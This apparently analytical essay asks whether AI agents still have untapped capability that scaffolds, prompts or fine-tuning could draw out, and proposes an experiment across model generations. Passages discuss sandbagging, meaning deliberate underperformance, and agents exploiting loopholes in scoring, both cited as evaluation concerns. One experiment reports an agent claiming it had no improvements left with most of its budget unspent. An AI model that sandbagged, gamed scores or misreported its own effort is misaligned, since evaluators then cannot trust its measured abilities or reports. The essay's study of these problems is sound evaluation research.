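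*Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) gives a better estimate of the available gain. It tested ten models in seven scaffolds on 274 work tasks, such as cleaning data or updating business records. Nine of the models scored 5.0 to 9.5 points higher in their best scaffold than in their worst. The tenth, Qwen3.8-27B, scored 65.1 in OpenCode and 25.9 in Goose, partly because it had trouble with Goose's tools.

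Yao and colleagues then chose the best scaffold for each model on some of the tasks and tested that choice on the rest. Compared with using one scaffold for every model, this changed the average score by at most 0.14 points and raised the share of tasks completed in full by about 2.6 points. So most of the apparent advantage of each model's best scaffold disappeared on new tasks.

A scaffold can still help a great deal if it removes a severe bottleneck. In *Same Model, Different Harness*, Lewis (2026) restricted a model to a 20,480-token context, far below what current agents normally have. A scaffold that shortened old tool results and reacted when work stalled raised the number of solved repairs from 43 to 72 out of 169. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, proposes that success rises steeply with the first few basic tools and then levels off,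 after which further work mainly improves safety and convenience. The paper presents this as an untested hypothesis, but the results above fit it well.

### A larger effect on research questions

The strongest evidence that scaffolds still matter comes from the research questions in GAIA. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) registered his predictions in advance and compared three scaffolds: a ReAct loop, one in which the model wrote a plan and then carried it out, and one with separate roles for planning, acting and rating progress. Five models attempted 139 questions three times in each scaffold.

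Starace predicted that the strongest models would depend less on the scaffold. This table gives the gap between each model's best and worst scaffold, in percentage points:

| Model | Easier questions, errors removed | Harder questions, errors counted as wrong | Harder questions, errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25 | 20 | 26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 | 10 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 | 14 | 28 |
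| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 17 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4 | 6 | 6 |

The prediction held for the Claude models on the easier questions but failed on the harder ones, where Opus 4.7 scored 56% in the ReAct loop and 84% with the three roles. The ten models in *Harness-Bench* did fit the prediction, as those with higher average scores tended to be less sensitive to the scaffold (rank correlation −0.76). Even so, the share of tasks the strongest model fully completed varied by nine points between scaffolds.

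Faults in the GAIA experiment make the 28-point gap hard to interpret. A software error interrupted many Claude attempts, mostly in the two planning scaffolds, and counting those attempts as failures reduces the gap to 14 points. Excluding them is reasonable because the model didn't cause the error, but if the error was more common on questions that needed more web pages, the remaining questions may have been easier. Starace completed 5,907 of the 6,255 planned attempts, and half of the 30 combinations of model, scaffold and difficulty were incomplete.

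The 28-point gap is also between scaffolds with different tools. The planning scaffolds had a web search tool and a text editor, while the ReAct loop had a web browser and no editor. The two planning scaffolds had the same tools, so comparing them is cleaner. On the harder questions, Gemini scored 86.0% when it planned and then acted, but 75.2% with the three roles. That difference of about 11 points is still larger than most in the coding studies.

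Starace also switched off the models' reasoning to save money, so a scaffold that makes a model write a plan may supply planning the model would normally do on its own. Liu and Han found weak evidence of this. When they turned off Qwen3.6's reasoning, its score fell by 11 points in the minimal mini-SWE-agent but rose slightly in the two fuller scaffolds. With only 45 tasks, this could be chance, but it is a reason to doubt that gaps this large would appear in normal use.

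### The dispute over an untapped surplus

In 2025, people working on AI safety argued online about whether current models had a lot of untapped ability. Those who thought so argued that companies race to build the next model before they understand the last one. People discovered much of what GPT-3 could do only after its release, as they improved their prompts and tools. If the same is true of newer models, a safety threshold based on measured ability may take effect too late.

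One critic replied that the surplus of untapped ability had probably shrunk or stayed level since GPT-4. Developers now use reinforcement learning at scale, which should bring out most of the easily reached ability on the kinds of task it covers. Spending very large sums on each task might add the equivalent of 6 to 12 months of progress, but this would be impractical. The critic accepted that models might still have untapped ability on messy tasks with unclear goals. As a cautious bound, an evaluator could assume that better elicitation would raise a model's performance on those tasks to its level on the tasks it had trained for.

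Others argued about coding scaffolds. One side said that products such as Cursor and Claude Code exist because they make models much better at programming. The other side replied that Claude Opus 4 scored about 67% on SWE-bench with just a command line, compared with 74% in a better set-up, and that OpenAI's post-training had improved GPT-4 far more than METR's scaffolds had. The later comparisons support this reply for software benchmarks, but they don't measure how useful a product is to a person working with it.

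Participants agreed less about agents that ran a simulated vending business or used a computer through its screen. One thought that many of these agents' errors came from a lack of elicitation, since the same models made fewer such errors in Claude Code, where the scaffolding was better and the training more relevant. Another answered that models are generally worse at using a screen than at coding, so the additional errors don't prove that the models have untapped ability.

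A sceptic asked for a concrete task that models failed by default but could do with general scaffolding. The defender of the idea that models have untapped ability answered that people would know much more about using today's models in three years, so a lack of examples now meant little. That may be true, but it makes the claim almost impossible to test when it is made. Another participant suggested asking whether models from 6, 12 or 18 months earlier could match current ones with the best elicitation.

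### An agent that stops too early

A June 2026 experiment is the kind of example the sceptic wanted. Claude Opus 4.6 had to write a prompt that would make a smaller model produce poems a hidden judge would like. It could get a limited number of the judge's scores, called labels, and had to work out the judge's taste from them. The final score measured how well its last prompt did.

By default, the agent often left much of its budget unused, and it used a smaller share as the budget grew. A low score could therefore come from learning too little from each label or from stopping too soon, so the researchers separated the two causes.

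They first tried a general prompt with some advice on how to search and a note that the task was learnable. This raised scores without making the agent use more labels. They then changed what happened when the agent tried to finish:

| Change to the scaffold | Result |
|---|---|
| Tell the agent to work harder | In 13 of 15 runs, it said that it had no improvements left, with over half of the budget unspent on average |
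| Refuse to finish until 95% of the labels are spent | It wasted labels on very large batches |
| Start a fresh agent with a summary and the saved files | Among the highest scores |
| Compress the context every 40,000 tokens | Among the highest scores |

The general prompt and fresh restarts together roughly doubled the default score at every budget. With a budget of 1,000 labels, runs with restarts or compression used about 2.4 times as many tokens as runs with the prompt alone. Scores rose at about the same rate per token, so the gain came mainly from the agents working longer. The model evidently could have done better but tended to stop once its context grew long. Similarly, in TerminalHorizon's experiment with three-dimensional scans, an untuned agent stopped after 12 minutes even though it had 12 hours available.

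The note about learnability had an even larger relative effect on GPT-5.5. On its own, it raised the score from 0.133 to 0.412 on the experiment's normalised scale. Whether this is elicitation depends on what information the note contained. GPT-5.5 still had to discover the judge's taste for itself, but the note did disclose that a near-perfect prompt existed and would score around 9, and that a score of about 4 was far from the best.

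The note gives the agent information about the task. Without it, an agent with a score of 4 can't know whether it has reached the limit or should keep searching. A long prompt that urged the agent to try hard, without referring to the task, did not help, which suggests that the facts in the note mattered more than the encouragement. But people who sit an exam normally assume that the questions have answers, and a model that repairs software can usually assume that a repair exists. Telling the model that a solution exists restores an assumption that a human would start with.

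The note seems to count fairly as elicitation if the person using the agent would know the same thing. In open research, where nobody knows whether a better solution exists, it would be outside help. Giving agents the same note on tasks that are not learnable would show how much effort they waste when the assurance is false. Restarts and compression are better evidence of headroom because they add no information about the task. However, all of this evidence comes from one family of tasks, and other set-ups didn't help, including one in which a manager divided the budget among several agents.

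### Has the headroom moved to unfamiliar tasks?

If reinforcement learning brings out ability mainly on the tasks it covers, we would expect agents to be uneven, with more room to improve on tasks they have not practised. People at METR have suggested that similarity to training data is one cause of such unevenness. OpenAI's o3, for example, did much better on HCAST, a broad set of mostly software tasks, than on RE-Bench, which covers AI research. In the 2025 discussion *Why does METR score o3 as effective for such a long time*, someone who had tested the model guessed that this was because its training tasks looked more like HCAST.

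METR later gave a similar explanation for strong results on MirrorCode, in which an agent must write a program that reproduces the behaviour of an existing one. According to Epoch AI, the original program, its documentation and sample tests serve as a precise specification, and the new program's output must match the original's exactly. METR suggested that agents do well because the goal is so easy to check, because companies already train on similar tasks, or both. The two explanations are hard to separate, since tasks that can be checked automatically are also convenient for training.

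An analysis of METR's own tasks looked for these patterns and found almost none. GPT-5.4 rated each task on about 25 properties, including whether it resembled common training tasks and whether an agent could check its own progress. The analyst then compared the ratings with how much better or worse four recent models did than task length would predict. Only one property, whether known approaches were enough to solve the task, was barely significant, and only on one of three measures. This is weak evidence against METR's explanation, because the tasks were nearly all automatically graded technical work and may not have differed enough, and because GPT-5.4's ratings of how closely tasks resembled training tasks were guesses.

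Even a clear link between training and scores would not show that low-scoring models have untapped ability. METR found that time horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter on visual computer use than on software tasks, partly because of the models' poor vision, which a better prompt can't fix. METR also describes agents that solve hour-long coding problems but make disastrous mistakes when stocking a vending machine or organising a party. Those mistakes could come from poor elicitation or from missing skills.

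To test the idea properly, we need to know whether the same effort helps more on unfamiliar tasks. The results in *Harness-Bench* allow a rough attempt, because seven of the models also did 26 tasks involving images or other media, which agentic training may have covered less. These are the gaps between the best and worst scaffold:

| Model | 274 general tasks | 26 multimodal tasks |
|---|---|---|
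| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.6 points | 14.3 points |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 5.4 points | 20.2 points |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 5.0 points | 27.9 points |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 5.1 points | 23.8 points |
| Kimi-K3 | 9.5 points | 44.6 points |
| Gemma-4-31B | 7.4 points | 27.3 points |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 39.2 points | 37.4 points |

For six of the seven models, the gap between scaffolds is two to six times as large on the multimodal tasks. But random error shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks, so it should be about 3.2 times as large on the 26 multimodal tasks as on the 274 general ones. If the first six gaps on general tasks were pure noise, we would expect multimodal gaps of about 16 to 31 points, and most of the observed gaps are in or near that range. Kimi-K3's gap is larger, with scores of 28.1 in Codex and 72.7 in OpenClaw, though this may reflect how the scaffolds handle images rather than what the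 model has practised.

Web browsing results offer some further support. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured how closely model rankings agree across scaffolds, on a scale where 1 is full agreement. Agreement was 0.85 for CORE-Bench Hard, in which agents reproduce published research from its code, but only 0.15 for a test on live websites. The second figure is very uncertain, with a range from near zero to 0.58. A change in ranking also shows only that scaffolds suit some models better than others, which doesn't mean every model could score higher.

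Other unfamiliar tasks showed no such effect. Liu and Han ran DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on spreadsheet editing and found that scores differed by no more than two points between any two scaffolds. On a set of data-analysis problems, Claude Code came first in one run and last in the next. Liu and Han tested only one model, and developers may well train on such tasks. Companies don't publish their training tasks, so outsiders usually can't tell which tasks are unfamiliar to a model.

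### Fine-tuning models that are already agents

Further training can raise agentic scores where a new scaffold would do little. Qwen3.5-27B and Kimi K2.7 Code were already capable agents, yet the training described earlier raised their scores by 14 and 12 points. Some of that increase may be new skill, but a test that varied only the scaffold would probably have missed much of the available gain.

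Fine-tuning can also tie a model to the scaffold it was trained in. *DCAS* (2026) tested fine-tuned coding agents in several scaffolds and found that every agent did worse in at least one unfamiliar scaffold. Liu and Han cite losses of up to 29 points from that work, while the base models varied much less. Moving a fine-tuned model back to its familiar scaffold would raise its score a lot, but part of that gain would be recovered ability that fine-tuning had made dependent on the scaffold.

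A similar problem appears when the task changes. *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (2026) tested SWE-agent-LM-32B, the model tuned on about 5,000 repair trajectories, on writing a missing method in a software project. The model scored 66.6 when it received the file directly, 39.6 when it had to work as an agent with ten steps, and 63.5 with 75 steps. The smaller version scored higher with the scaffold (24.5) than without it (5.9). The agent loop mostly hindered the larger model on this task, and an evaluator who tested it only with the scaffold and the ten-step limit would have missed an ability it shows when given a single plain request.

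## What experiment would show that the headroom has shrunk?

The experiment would apply the same elicitation effort to models from 2023 to 2026 and measure how much it raises their scores on agentic tasks and on question answering. Agentic headroom has shrunk relative to question answering if the gain on agentic tasks has fallen more than the gain on question answering, and if scores approaching 100% can't explain the difference. Several of the studies described so far do part of this, but none does all of it.

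### Why rising scores are not enough

METR's time horizons, the task lengths at which models succeed half the time, have grown exponentially with no sign of slowing, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that by March 2026 the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours. Opus 4.5, released two and a half months earlier, had a time horizon of about five hours.

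The rate of growth is more certain than any single time horizon. The confidence interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR has few tasks that long, and METR warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long humans take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could change the time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

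Even a perfectly measured trend in time horizons would not show whether headroom has shrunk. Suppose tuning raises a 2023 model's time horizon from 4 minutes to 8 minutes, and a 2026 model's from 4 hours to 8 hours. The time horizon has grown 60-fold, but headroom is still a factor of two. If the 2026 model instead reached 8 hours by default and tuning added nothing, it would have no headroom, but a chart of tuned scores would look the same.

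The scores on METR's chart are close to tuned scores, because METR chooses a scaffold and fixes spurious failures for each model before the final test. Growth also sped up as companies scaled up reinforcement learning, but such training can both draw out existing ability and teach new ability, so the timing isn't evidence for one explanation over the other.

### The same effort for every model

The experiment needs models from each year between 2023 and 2026, a set of agentic tasks, a set of questions, and levels of effort that are the same for every model. One version could use these levels:

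| Effort | Agentic tasks | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Default | Plain prompt, simple loop, one attempt | Plain prompt, one answer |
| Tuned prompt and scaffold | 40 hours of an engineer's time | 40 hours of an engineer's time |
| Repeated sampling | Eight attempts, from which the model picks one | Eight answers, from which the model picks one |
| Fine-tuning | 100, then 5,000 successful attempts | 100, then 5,000 correct answers |

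The group for each year should include models from several developers. In Starace's GAIA tests, the three-role scaffold helped the Claude models on harder questions but not the models from other companies. If the 2023 models were all from OpenAI and the 2026 models were all from Anthropic, a difference between companies could look like a change over time.

The quantity of interest is the change in headroom on agentic tasks minus the change on questions. With H as headroom and e as a level of effort,

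Δ(e) = [H(new, agentic, e) − H(old, agentic, e)] − [H(new, questions, e) − H(old, questions, e)]

A negative Δ means that headroom shrank more on agentic tasks than on questions. Subtracting the change on questions removes anything that affects both kinds of task equally, such as newer models needing less careful prompts. The earlier comparison of chat and agentic checkpoints also subtracted one change from another, but it used gains in scores instead of changes in headroom.

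The questions must also be tested across the full range of effort, as results from *Pencil Puzzle Bench* (2026) show. In this benchmark, a model solves logic puzzles either in a single answer or as an agent that makes moves and checks the board. Without extended thinking, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 both solved 0.3% of puzzles in a single answer, while the agentic score rose from 3.3% to 30.0%. With extended thinking, Opus 4.6 solved 27.3% in a single answer. On 84 puzzles that it tried both ways, it scored 28.6% in a single answer and 33.3% as an agent. Testing only at the default settings would have hidden this large single-answer headroom and made the progress look purely agentic.

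Counting a question as solved if any of several sampled answers is right would make every model appear to have large headroom on multiple-choice questions. With four options, a model that guesses at random will get at least one of eight answers right 90% of the time. It is better to make the model choose one of its attempts, or to use open-ended questions.

### Headroom near the top of the scale

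Newer models usually start with higher scores, which leaves them fewer points to gain. Suppose tuning raises an old model from 20% to 45% and a new one from 80% to 92%. The gain falls from 25 points to 12, so headroom appears to have roughly halved.

Headroom barely changed if we measure it in log-odds instead. The log-odds of a success rate *p* are ln(p / (1 − p)), which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. On this scale, the old model gained 1.19 and the new one gained 1.06. We could also measure headroom as the share of failures that tuning removed. That share is 31% for the old model and 60% for the new one, which suggests that headroom nearly doubled.

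The choice of scale can even reverse the sign of Δ. Here are the same agentic scores with some invented scores for questions:

| | Old model | New model | Change in headroom, points | Change in headroom, log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agentic tasks | 20% to 45% | 80% to 92% | −13 | −0.13 |
| Questions | 60% to 70% | 90% to 92% | −8 | −0.20 |
| Δ | | | −5 | +0.07 |

In points, agentic headroom shrank more than headroom on questions. In log-odds, it shrank less.

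No scale is correct for every purpose. The best way to avoid having to choose one is to give newer models harder tasks, so that every model starts at around 30%. The evaluator should choose these tasks using separate attempts from the ones that are scored, because a model that failed a task once through bad luck will tend to do better next time even without help. The harder tasks may also require different skills, so it would be wise to report Δ on both scales and draw a conclusion only if they agree.

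Published scores give some idea of how much this matters in practice. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent systems, lists GPT-4o at 23.2% in one scaffold and 38.8% in another. Versions of GPT-5 scored 72.8% and 80.0%. The gap roughly halved, from 15.6 to 7.2 percentage points and from 0.74 to 0.40 in log-odds. But these scores come from different sources, and the two GPT-5 scores may be for different versions and settings.

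*Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026), a study of 19 coding agents, found that the gap between agent frameworks fell from 19.4 points to 3.8 and then 0.9 over three generations of models. The effect of choosing between these frameworks really did shrink, and a ceiling on scores can't explain the drop. A gap of 19.4 points equals at least 0.79 in log-odds anywhere on the scale, and a strong model would have to solve more than 98% of the tasks for a gap of 0.9 points to equal that much. However, a small gap between two frameworks doesn't rule out a third approach that would beat both, and the study has no matching series for questions.

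### Could time horizons solve the ceiling problem?

Time horizons have no upper limit in principle, so headroom could be measured in doublings. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) describe a version of METR's method that assumes

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂(t)

where t is the task's length in human time, α depends on the model, and β is how much each doubling of length reduces the log-odds of success. The 50% time horizon is the length at which the right-hand side is zero, or 2^(α/β). If tuning adds δ to the log-odds at every length, it multiplies the time horizon by 2^(δ/β). With β = 0.6, for example, a gain of 1.19 is worth about two doublings.

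The conversion works only if every doubling of task length adds the same amount of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed results for 26 models on METR's 228 tasks and found that difficulty hardly changes between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Raising a time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. GPT-4's estimated time horizon is 4 minutes, so a small improvement could multiply it several times over. The same improvement would increase a newer model's time horizon by a much smaller factor, so headroom would seem to have shrunk.

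Time horizons are thus best suited to models whose horizons are between 30 minutes and 16 hours, a range of only five doublings. GPT-4 is below that range, and the strongest models of 2026 are near the top or above it. METR's November update mentions the same difficulty in its title. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are "getting harder to measure".

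### When does fine-tuning reveal the full ability?

Fine-tuning is the strongest form of effort in the design, but the fine-tuned score may not be the most a model can do. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* examines when it is justified to treat the score as that upper limit. The paper focuses mainly on sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms, but Redwood expects similar arguments to apply to other causes of underperformance.

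Redwood's argument depends on three conditions. The model must underperform on the training tasks in the same way as on the test tasks, or training can't correct the problem. Underperforming must also lower the reward or raise the loss. The training must also be effective enough to remove behaviour it penalises.

Some chat habits meet these conditions well. A model that stops to ask for approval will probably do so on most agentic tasks, including those used for training. If nobody answers, it fails the task and gets no reward. "Carry on without asking" is also a simple rule, and Redwood argues that a model needs very few examples to learn simple rules such as not refusing.

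The argument is weaker for other kinds of untapped ability. Demonstrations are expensive, and a handful may not be enough. A rare mistake has little effect on the average loss, so training may not correct it. Training may also be unable to teach some abilities, such as learning from experience over a month-long task, if the training algorithm works poorly on very long sequences.

Demonstrations can also teach the wrong strategy. Redwood notes that agents on RE-Bench called the scoring function about eight times as often as the human experts. A model trained to copy those experts might do worse than one that used its own methods. Reinforcement learning avoids this, but only if the model tries good strategies often enough to learn them.

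These failures could distort Δ. Researchers can train a 2023 model on demonstrations from far stronger models, which may teach it new skills and so exaggerate its headroom. The strongest model of 2026 has no better teacher, so demonstrations may add nothing even if it has unused ability. Headroom would then appear to shrink for reasons unrelated to elicitation. To reduce this bias, researchers could train every model on its own successful attempts, using easier practice tasks for weaker models.

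### What each explanation predicts

Agentic training may have fixed a format mismatch in general, taught a missing ability, or fixed only the formats it covered and left headroom in the rest. These three accounts predict different results:

| Measurement | Format mismatch, now fixed | Missing ability, since learned | Headroom moved to untrained formats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain from light effort, 2023 chat models | Large | Small | Large |
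| Gain from light effort, 2026 models, familiar format | Small | Small | Small |
| Δ, familiar formats | Negative | Near zero | Negative |
| Drop in score in an unfamiliar format, 2026 models | Small | Small, or hard to reverse | Large |
| Recovery after a few examples of that format | Little to recover | Little | Nearly complete |

All three accounts predict that 2026 models gain little from light effort in a familiar format, so we can't use the small scaffold effects reported in recent software studies to decide which is right. Results from 2023 models would help distinguish missing ability from the other two explanations, and tests in unfamiliar formats would distinguish a general fix from a limited one.

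To run this last test, researchers would invent a new tool format and change nothing else about the task. They could rename the tools, reorder their arguments, and use a new syntax for calls and results. Suppose a model solves 70% of tasks in its usual format and 45% in the new one. The researchers then show it ten examples of the new format from unrelated tasks. If the score rises to 66%, the model has recovered 84% of the loss, and it already had the ability. If the score rises only to 48%, the ability may be tied to the familiar format in a way that examples can't easily undo, or the new format may simply be harder to use. Training one open model thoroughly in the new format would help distinguish these possibilities.

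Existing results suggest that some skills depend on the format. *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* found that models trained in SWE-agent beat the original model at writing missing methods when all of them used SWE-agent, but the 32-billion-parameter version did not beat it without the scaffold. In *Neurodata Without Boredom* (2026), which tests agents on reusing neuroscience data, GPT did worse after a switch to the Terminus scaffold, while Claude Opus showed no significant change. Qin and colleagues found that their ranking of base models changed somewhat between scaffolds, and they recommend training models to depend less on any one scaffold.

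Neither study of trained agents checked whether a few examples of the new format would restore the score. A drop in score alone is consistent with both untapped ability and a skill the model never learned in a general form.

### Controls

The models need equal token budgets, because newer ones often work longer on each task. A generous budget may still favour models that can use it, so comparing the models at several budgets would help. METR checks whether the models it tests had enough tokens before it publishes a time horizon.

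All the tasks and questions should be newer than the newest model's training data. Otherwise that model may have seen the answers. Leaked answers to the tasks would raise its default score and make its headroom look small, while leaked answers to the questions would push Δ in the opposite direction.

Cheating can inflate or hide headroom. An agent that makes eight attempts has eight chances to find a loophole, and fine-tuning on successful attempts can teach it to exploit one. METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to find suspicious runs, which several people then review. The experiment would need these checks at every level of effort, including the default.

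Researchers should also decide in advance how much effort to spend tuning each model, and keep the practice tasks separate from the test tasks. In *Neurodata Without Boredom*, prompt engineering significantly improved scores, but the researchers wrote one of the prompts after seeing how agents failed, so some of that gain may not carry over to new tasks. Engineers also get better with practice, so they should tune the models in random order. They should use present-day methods on the old models too, because comparing a 2023 model tuned in 2023 with a 2026 model tuned in 2026 would mix changes in the models with changes in what people know about tuning them.

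Researchers disagree somewhat about whether each model should get its own scaffold. *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target* (2026) recommends a fixed or closely matched scaffold for comparing models, because tuning the scaffold separately for each model compares whole agent systems instead. Measuring headroom requires both a shared scaffold for the default score and individual tuning for the tuned score. The amount of tuning effort must be the same for each model.

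The experiment would also have to be large. Δ depends on eight scores: a default and a tuned score for each of two generations on each of two kinds of task. With 500 tasks and scores near 50%, each score has a standard error of about 2.2 points. If the errors were independent, the standard error of Δ would be 6.3 points, too large to detect a true difference of 5 points. Either using the same tasks before and after tuning or making several attempts at each task would remove much of this noise.

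### Open models and closed ones

Outside researchers could run every level of effort on open models. Llama 2 chat could represent 2023, and Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 the following years. Their weights are downloadable, so researchers can fine-tune them and the old versions won't disappear. The main drawback is that the results may not apply to the strongest closed models.

Outsiders can usually change a closed model's prompt, scaffold and number of attempts, but can do little or no fine-tuning. They also don't know which tool formats the developer used in training, so they can't be sure that a format they invent is new to the model. The developer could check this, search its training data for the test tasks, and fine-tune its older models.

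A laboratory could also measure headroom in matched chat and agentic checkpoints made from the same base model. This would isolate the effect of agentic training, which comparing models from different years can't do because their pretraining also differs. Full-scale reinforcement learning is expensive, but researchers could run a smaller version on an open base model. They would choose which tool formats to use in the agentic training and hold others back. If the held-back formats were also absent from the pretraining data, researchers could use them to test whether the training had removed the headroom or only moved it to unfamiliar formats.
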